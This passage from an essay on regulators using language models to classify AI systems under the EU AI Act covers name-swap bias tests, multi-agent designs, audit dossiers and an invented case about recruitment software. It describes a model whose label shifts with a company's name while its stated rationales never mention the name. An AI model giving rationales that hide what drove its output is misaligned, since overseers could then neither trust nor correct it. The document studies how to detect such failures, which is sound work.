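The name-swapping test for a batch of files can also protect a firm in a live case. The authority runs the file several times as submitted, then the same number of times under a different company name, with the documents in another order, or without the official's remark about the expected result. Suppose the model classifies the admissions program as high-risk in 18 of 20 runs under the firm's own name and in 9 of 20 under a familiar company's name. Chance alone would produce a gap that large less than 1%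 of the time. The official should then classify the program without the model and recheck other firms' files.

The test is more informative when combined with written rules. If the authority re-runs only the extraction of facts, it can see which value changed. For example, the model might read "officers may consult the flag" as an influence on the decision under one name and as harmless under the other, so the official knows to reread that sentence.

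Someone has to decide in advance which facts are irrelevant, and the test doesn't cover facts that nobody thought of. Changing the company name may also have little effect if the address and the slightly foreign English remain. Careless editing can make the comparison invalid too. In *Accountable AI with Grounded, Faithful, Consistent, Actionable Rationales*, a clinician found only about 80% of the altered patient records valid. Authorities should do better, because replacing a name is easier than rewriting a medical history. Passing the test shows only that the model treats firms alike, so a model that overlooks every ranking feature would still pass easily.

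### Several models with different interests

Hofweber, Sudmann and Pournaras (2026), in *AI-Mediated Explainable Regulation for Justice*, propose using many models instead of one. They write about how agencies make regulations, which they consider slow to change, poorly explained and too open to lobbying. In their system, each affected group would have its own AI agent, which would learn the group's preferences from what members enter on a website or phone app. An explicit rule would combine these preferences into a recommendation. A human regulator could reject it, but might have to publish the reasons.

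One example is where to put several polluting power plants. Under a simple majority vote, most residents would choose to put all the plants in one neighbourhood. A rule that gives more weight to people who would suffer more may spread the plants across the city. The regulator's choice of rule expresses a value that the public can see.

Nobody has built this system, and its explanations would be only partly transparent, because the agents representing each group would be learned models. The main objection to using it for classification is that preferences are the wrong input. Whether the admissions program ranks applicants does not depend on how many people want it to be exempt. Hofweber and colleagues could reply that their proposal is for decisions that trade one value against another, such as setting a pollution limit, and it is more persuasive for those decisions.

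Another design gives models opposing roles instead of having them vote. *Towards Trustworthy Legal AI through LLM Agents and Formal Reasoning* (2025) describes L4L, a system for criminal cases. A prosecution agent and a defence agent separately extract the facts and propose the statutes that apply. A solver checks both accounts for consistency, and another agent writes the judgment. The paper reports that L4L chose statutes, verdicts and sentences much better than plain language models did.

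For the admissions program, one model could argue for the firm and another for rejected applicants, who otherwise have almost no say in the procedure. Prompting the second model to argue for the applicants should make it more likely to look for the ranking feature. The authority could use models from different developers so that they are less likely to miss the same things, though they may have been trained on much of the same text.

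### A dossier on each system

Technical safeguards protect firms only if authorities have to use them. Caputo proposes three changes to US administrative law that would push agencies toward using them.

One proposal would require a "Model and System Dossier" for any AI system that an agency relies on in making rules or deciding cases. The dossier would record what the system does, where its data came from, how well it performs for different groups, how testers tried to make it fail, what has changed since, and which officials are responsible. It would also record whether a person reviews each output and how often reviewers disagree with the system. The dossier would be part of the administrative record, so a challenger could attack its gaps in court.

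The obvious objection is cost, and Caputo's own complaint that US agencies already have too much procedure supports it. Changing one number in the limit for fine particles in the air recently took three years and a 200-page preamble. He replies that one dossier serves every decision made with the same system, and that checking is generally cheaper than producing. He adds that his proposal fails if the cost of audits grows in step with the complexity of the models.

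Nobody yet has the data to check whether this condition is met. The condition also makes the proposal less attractive for small authorities, because a national regulator that issues six classification orders a year would spread the cost of a dossier over only six orders. The argument is stronger for a single tool, with one dossier, shared by all the EU's authorities.

### New process when a model changes the rule

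The second proposal concerns updates. Suppose an agency's old model treated a flag as harmless unless officers had to act on it, and the new one treats every flag as a material influence. Firms now face a stricter rule, although the text of the law hasn't changed. Caputo would require the agency to update the dossier, give notice and explain the expected effect whenever a change significantly alters the results, the factors behind them or their effects on different groups. These steps are less demanding than the full procedure for making a regulation.

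US agencies could object by citing *Perez v. Mortgage Bankers Association* (2015), in which the Supreme Court held that courts may not demand more procedure than the Administrative Procedure Act requires when an agency changes its interpretation of a rule. Caputo answers that a change of this kind amends the rule in substance. An agency would say that its model merely interprets the rule, and a court might well agree for a phrase like "materially influences".

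The agency may not know when a model has changed. Between March and April 2026, Simpson and colleagues saw GPT-5.4's score on 58 insurance scenarios rise from 96.6% to 100% with the same prompt, the same model name and no notice of a new version. Even though the score improved, a firm that received its label in March would want to know about the change. The agency can detect such shifts by re-running a fixed set of old files every month. It can prevent them by running a downloadable model on its own computers, though that model would be somewhat weaker.

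Prompts need the same treatment, since a new standing instruction can change the rule without any update to the model. Caputo's change log would cover both the model and the processing around it, and the duty to give notice should too.

### Deference to agencies that audit their tools

Under the third proposal, courts would presume that the technical side of a decision is reasonable if the agency has met specified audit standards, including independent verification. A challenger could still win by identifying a specific flaw, such as a bias the auditors missed. Caputo prefers this to making agencies explain AI-assisted decisions in the traditional way. He argues that such explanations prove only that the agency can give a convincing account.

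But an audit, like any other validation, measures average performance and cannot supply the exact grounds that Article 18 requires in each case. The best reply is to limit the presumption to the tool's general reliability. The authority can then fairly cite the audit if the admissions firm argues that the tool is generally unreliable. But if the firm argues that its program does not rank anyone, the audit is irrelevant, and the authority has to point to evidence in the file that it does.

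Good average performance therefore cannot excuse poor reasons in a single case. The proposal works as an addition to reasons, but parts of Caputo's argument read as if it should replace them, which would leave the losing firm with nothing specific to dispute.

Audits may also become a formality. A court would check that the agency followed the audit procedure, and, as Caputo complains, agencies are good at producing paperwork that survives review. He suggests several layers of auditors: a unit inside the agency, outside bodies such as the Government Accountability Office, and a central office for the systems with the greatest impact. He also wants agencies to track how quickly officials approve a model's recommendations and how often they reject them. He argues that audits, unlike a court's review of human reasoning, can be tested against outcomes.

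Until courts have ruled on Article 6, auditors could add deliberately faulty files to the queue and count how many the tool and the official catch, a number the agency cannot raise by writing a longer report. One file might contain an invented quotation, and another might have a ranking feature hidden in an annex.

### What suits a firm and what suits an authority

A provider claiming the exemption has to show that one of the four conditions holds, so deriving the label from written rules suits its documentation. Its engineers can check each extracted fact against the actual product, which an official reading the manual cannot do. The list of decisive facts is also useful after filing. If the exemption depends on the program not ranking anyone, the people planning new features know that adding ranking would end it.

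Re-running the model makes a firm's file more credible only if the firm saves every run, which Article 6(4) does not require. Using a model to generate arguments for rejected applicants is an easy way to find weaknesses before filing. But if those arguments include evidence that the flag influences officers, and the firm claims the exemption anyway, the output could help an authority prove that the firm meant to circumvent the rules.

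An authority should check every citation in an order, since the order binds someone else. Only the authority holds many firms' files, so it is best placed to test whether names affect labels. Its lawyers can publish the coded rules and let firms dispute them.

When a condition depends on an open term like "materially influences", an official should decide whether it is met. The tool should leave the value blank, show the official the passages on both sides, and require a choice with a written reason. It then applies the rules to the official's finding to compute the label, and the order quotes the official's reason. This takes longer than approving a finished draft, perhaps an hour for a contested file. An official in a hurry could still paste in a reason from a chatbot, and none of these designs would detect it.

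## One classification followed through the tests

In February 2028 a Polish firm called Brzezik starts selling recruitment software across the EU. The software copies CV contents into fields such as "degree", "employer" and "skills", and marks each CV "useful" or "less useful" for a vacancy. Brzezik used a language model to write its Article 6(4) file, in which it claims the exemption for a narrow procedural task. A rejected applicant complains to another member state's market surveillance authority. The authority asks for the file, and its own language model labels the software high-risk and drafts a decision.

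Brzezik, its documents and the dispute are invented. The law is real, but the case assumes that the final guidelines keep the wording of the 2026 draft.

Under that draft, the European Commission expects a provider's file to cover the system's intended purpose, why its use is on the Annex III list, which condition for the exemption applies and why, and why the system does not profile anyone. Brzezik's file covers the first three properly. Its only sentence on profiling is that the software "takes no automated decisions about individuals". This is true, but it doesn't show that the software does no profiling, because software can profile people without deciding anything about them.

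### Working out the right label

Point 4(a) of Annex III covers AI for recruiting or selecting people, including software that analyses and filters job applications. Brzezik accepts that its software falls under this listed use, since it would not otherwise need the exemption, and the dispute is about the exemption.

Brzezik has a good argument for the half of its product that copies CVs into fields, because turning unstructured data into structured data is a standard example of a narrow procedural task. The other half, the mark, is the problem. Under the European Commission's draft, a program that scans visa files, sorts the documents into fixed folders and detects duplicates can qualify, but only if it does not rank or hide documents, suggest next steps, or label anything "useful" or "less useful". The Commission reasons that such a label is a value judgement about data that matters to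 the decision, so it probably affects the assessment more than a procedural task would. The law firm Freshfields reads the draft the same way in *EU AI Act Unpacked #32* (2026).

The Commission's reason for its warning applies to Brzezik's software because the "less useful" mark depends on the applicant's skills and work history. The software also uses the words that the Commission warns about, but the wording alone would not be enough. If the software marked only blank or unreadable scans "less useful", it would be rating the scan rather than the applicant. The Commission accepts a similar tool that flags incomplete forms so that applicants can correct them.

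The examples on the European Commission's *Employment* page support the same conclusion. A tool that sorts candidates into groups such as "high fit" and "low fit" is high-risk, even though recruiters can override it. A tool that checks whether an applicant belongs to a bar association is exempt. Its output is also one of two words, "confirmed" or "not confirmed", but it reports a fact from an official register, and no register records whether an applicant is useful.

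Brzezik could instead rely on the condition for preparatory tasks, but the European Commission does not count a specific evaluation of a case as preparatory. A mark given to one person's CV for one vacancy is such an evaluation.

Even if all of this is wrong, the software can't qualify for the exemption because it profiles people. It processes CVs automatically, CVs are personal data, and the mark is a judgement about how well someone suits a job. The software is therefore high-risk no matter how little attention recruiters pay to the mark.

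An authority has to argue this point itself because the European Commission's recruitment examples contain little it can cite. The Commission labels nine of them high-risk but gives profiling as a reason only in the one on background checks. In the others, it mostly relies on the tool's influence over who gets a job. Several of those tools plainly evaluate people too, so the Commission probably saw no need to mention profiling.

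### Two drafts of the authority's reasons

Before deciding, the authority sends Brzezik its preliminary view. Brzezik replies that the mark is only advisory and submits logs from three customers, whose recruiters opened 94% of the CVs marked "less useful". It also compares the mark to the check of bar membership, which is exempt.

The authority could issue this generic draft:

> The authority has reviewed the technical documentation in light of Article 6 and the Commission's guidelines. AI systems used in recruitment can significantly affect careers and fundamental rights. This system processes job applications and produces outputs that support recruitment decisions, so it goes beyond a narrow procedural task and materially influences the outcome of decision-making. Human oversight does not alter this conclusion. The authority has considered the provider's observations, and they do not justify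 a different assessment. The system is therefore high-risk.

Or it could issue this detailed one:

> The software analyses job applications (manual, p. 6), a use listed in Annex III, point 4(a). Brzezik accepts this (file, p. 2). Copying a CV into fields (manual, pp. 7–10) can be a narrow procedural task. Marking the CV "useful" or "less useful" for a vacancy (manual, p. 14) is not, because it evaluates the applicant's skills and experience before a recruiter does. Brzezik replies that the mark is advisory and that recruiters opened 94% of the CVs marked "less useful" (reply, p. 3). We accept that figure, but it does not show that recruiters ignored the mark when they assessed those CVs, and the software lists "useful" CVs first (manual, p. 15). Brzezik also compares the mark to a check of bar membership (reply, p. 5), but that check reports a fact, whereas the mark evaluates a person for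 a particular job. For the same reason, the mark is not a preparatory task. The software produces the mark by comparing an applicant's work history and skills with the vacancy (technical documentation, p. 22). This is automated processing of personal data to evaluate a person, which is profiling. The software is high-risk for this reason alone, even if the mark has no influence on recruiters. A language model proposed the high-risk label and wrote a first draft of this decision. The undersigned official read the pages cited, considered Brzezik's reply and decided on the grounds above.

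### Whether either draft would hold up in court

The generic draft gives the right label, and nothing in it is clearly false. But it would probably fail, because Article 18 of the 2019 regulation requires a decision to state its exact grounds. EU courts let context fill gaps, and Brzezik knows its own product. Even so, Brzezik can't tell from the draft whether the authority objects to the extraction, the mark or both, so it doesn't know what to change. The draft also doesn't address Brzezik's logs. It omits profiling, the authority's strongest ground, and under the rule in *Michel* the authority probably could not add that ground once Brzezik had sued.

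The detailed draft should pass. Brzezik can dispute any numbered point, for instance by showing that the software lists CVs in order of arrival. That would weaken point 3, but the decision would still stand because point 5 supports the label independently. The answer on the logs is also fair to Brzezik, since the authority accepts the figure and explains why it proves less than Brzezik thinks. This is more useful to a court than dismissing the figure.

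Neither text proves that its reasons are the real ones, but only the detailed one allows a good test. The authority can remove the mark from the file, re-run the model, and see whether the classification changes. It can't test "recruitment is a sensitive area" this way, because that is true of every recruitment tool, including the exempt ones.

Point 6 of the detailed draft suggests that an official made the decision but does not prove it, since a model could have written the sentence and an official could have signed it unread. Better evidence would come from outside the text, such as dated notes on the manual or a saved first draft showing the official's corrections. If the model had first written that recruiters "rarely open" the "less useful" CVs, and the official had struck this out after reading the logs, the authority could show that someone had weighed Brzezik's reply. The generic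 draft mentions no feature of the software, so the authority would have to rely on evidence from outside the text.

Neither Article 18 nor the AI Act's procedure for reclassifying a system requires the authority to disclose that it used a model. The generic draft leaves this out, which is probably lawful unless national law requires more, as French law may. Point 6 discloses more than the authority has to, and it gives Brzezik a reason to ask for the prompt and the raw outputs, although its right to see them is uncertain.

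A US court would apply one test to both the reasons and the decision. It would probably send the generic draft back to the agency because nothing in it links the conclusion to any fact about the software.

### Six labels in a hundred

Brzezik sues over the detailed draft, and the court lets its expert use the authority's model. The expert runs the file 100 times with a well-known local company's name in place of Brzezik's and changes nothing else. The label flips to "not high-risk" in 6 runs. No rationale under either name mentions the company's name as a reason.

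The court first needs 100 control runs under Brzezik's own name. If 5 of them give "not high-risk", the new name has made no measurable difference. If all 100 give "high-risk", chance alone would produce a gap of 6 or more in either direction only about 3% of the time. That would be reasonable but not overwhelming evidence that the name matters.

Suppose the court accepts it. The order's statement of reasons is still adequate, because Brzezik can understand it and the court can check it. The label is still right, and the model gave the same label 94 times even under the local company's name. The authority also has no choice under the profiling rule. In *Geist v Commission* (1983), the Court of Justice held that a person has no legitimate interest in having a decision annulled for a procedural defect if annulment could only lead to an identical decision. National courts have their own rules,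 but many would reach a similar result. Brzezik would therefore probably lose on its own classification.

The company would have a stronger complaint about how the authority works. Article 18 of the TFEU (not Article 18 of the 2019 regulation) bans discrimination on grounds of nationality, and companies can rely on it. A Polish name is an obvious proxy for nationality, and discrimination need not be intentional. The court could reasonably ask the authority to explain the gap, since only the authority has the logs and the other firms' files. The authority could not answer by pointing out that no rationale mentions the name. The name was also missing from the rationales in the six runs where the label changed, so its absence is no evidence that it had no effect.

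A finding against the authority would not exempt Brzezik. It would be sensible for the authority to stop using the tool until it has fixed the problem, and to recheck the files of local firms that the model exempted. Those files matter more than Brzezik's, because a name is unlikely to change the result in a clear case. In closer cases, the gap could be much larger than 6 in 100.

The detailed draft is most vulnerable if the official merely read it and signed. The authority must examine the case carefully and impartially, but the only real examination would have been by a tool that treats names differently. The order might still stand under *Geist*, but the authority would be defending a correct result it had reached improperly.

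The order should survive if the official checked the file independently. Looking up the cited pages is not enough, because a reader who already knows the proposed answer tends to find support for it. Before opening the model's output, the official should read the manual, the technical documentation and Brzezik's reply, then write down a label and the main grounds for it. If those notes identify the mark and explain why it is profiling, the name's effect on the model did not determine the result. Officials can be prejudiced about names too, so the authority would be wise to remove the name from the copy they read.

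It also helps the authority that an applicant's complaint, and not the model, led it to Brzezik's file.

### If the software only extracts fields

After losing, Brzezik removes the mark. The new version copies information from each CV into fields and stores it in a database that recruiters can search. Brzezik claims the exemption again, and this time lawyers could reasonably disagree about whether it applies.

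The best argument for the exemption is that the European Commission lists almost the same product as exempt. That product recognises information in CVs and organises it in an internal database for recruiters to search. In its reasons, the Commission calls this a narrow procedural task, which is the condition in Article 6(3)(a), but it cites point (d), which covers preparatory tasks.

This is probably a slip, but it affects what Brzezik should enter in the register. Under the draft, a procedural task can take place while someone is assessing applicants, but a preparatory task must come before the assessment. Recruiters will search the database throughout the selection process, so Brzezik might have trouble relying on point (d) alone. The European Commission accepts that both conditions can apply to the same task, and Brzezik would be safer claiming both. Lawyers also blur the two conditions.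 Freshfields discusses a tool for writing job descriptions under the preparatory condition, though the Commission exempts it under the procedural one.

The best argument against the exemption comes from another of the European Commission's examples, a recruitment agency's tool that the Commission labels high-risk. The tool searches social media, job boards and the agency's own CV database for people who meet criteria that recruiters have entered, such as years of experience, and produces a shortlist. If 80 people apply for a job and a recruiter filters Brzezik's database by one criterion, at least five years of experience, the recruiter might see 12 names, which is very like a shortlist.

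A lawyer for Brzezik would reply that the recruiter chose the criterion and an ordinary database search applied it, so the AI only filled in the fields. A lawyer for the rejected applicants would point out that the AI had to work out each applicant's years of experience. One applicant had two part-time jobs at once and then a year of parental leave. Depending on how the software counts, she has six years or four, and with four the search excludes her before anyone reads her CV. Under the European Commission's draft, analysis that affects who reaches the later stages counts as filtering.

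Whether the new version profiles anyone is also debatable. According to the European Commission, simply classifying people by characteristics such as age or height is not necessarily profiling, because profiling involves some prediction, assessment or judgement. Copying "BSc Chemistry, 2019" from a CV doesn't involve any of these, but filling in a field called "seniority" or "leadership skills" from a description of someone's past jobs does. A "years of experience" field falls in between.

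The new version is probably exempt if its fields only restate what the CV contains, the recruiter controls the search, and the software does not rank applicants by merit. It would lose the exemption if it inferred qualities that the applicant had not claimed, and could lose it if Brzezik advertised the fields as input for a customer's ranking software. The European Commission lets a procedural component keep its exemption only if it is genuinely separable and does not feed outputs that materially influence an individual case.

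If the authority disagreed and labelled the new version high-risk, it would have to explain why the software resembles the agency's search tool more than the exempt database. A language model could write that explanation, but it could also write an equally fluent one for the opposite label. An official therefore has to choose the label, and should record the reasons before asking the model for a draft.

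The name test would also matter more. If changing Brzezik's name flipped the label for this version in 6 of 100 runs, the authority could not rely on *Geist*, because it might decide differently if it reconsidered the file. Unless the court was willing to settle the classification itself, it would have good reason to annul the order and make the authority start again without the model's label.
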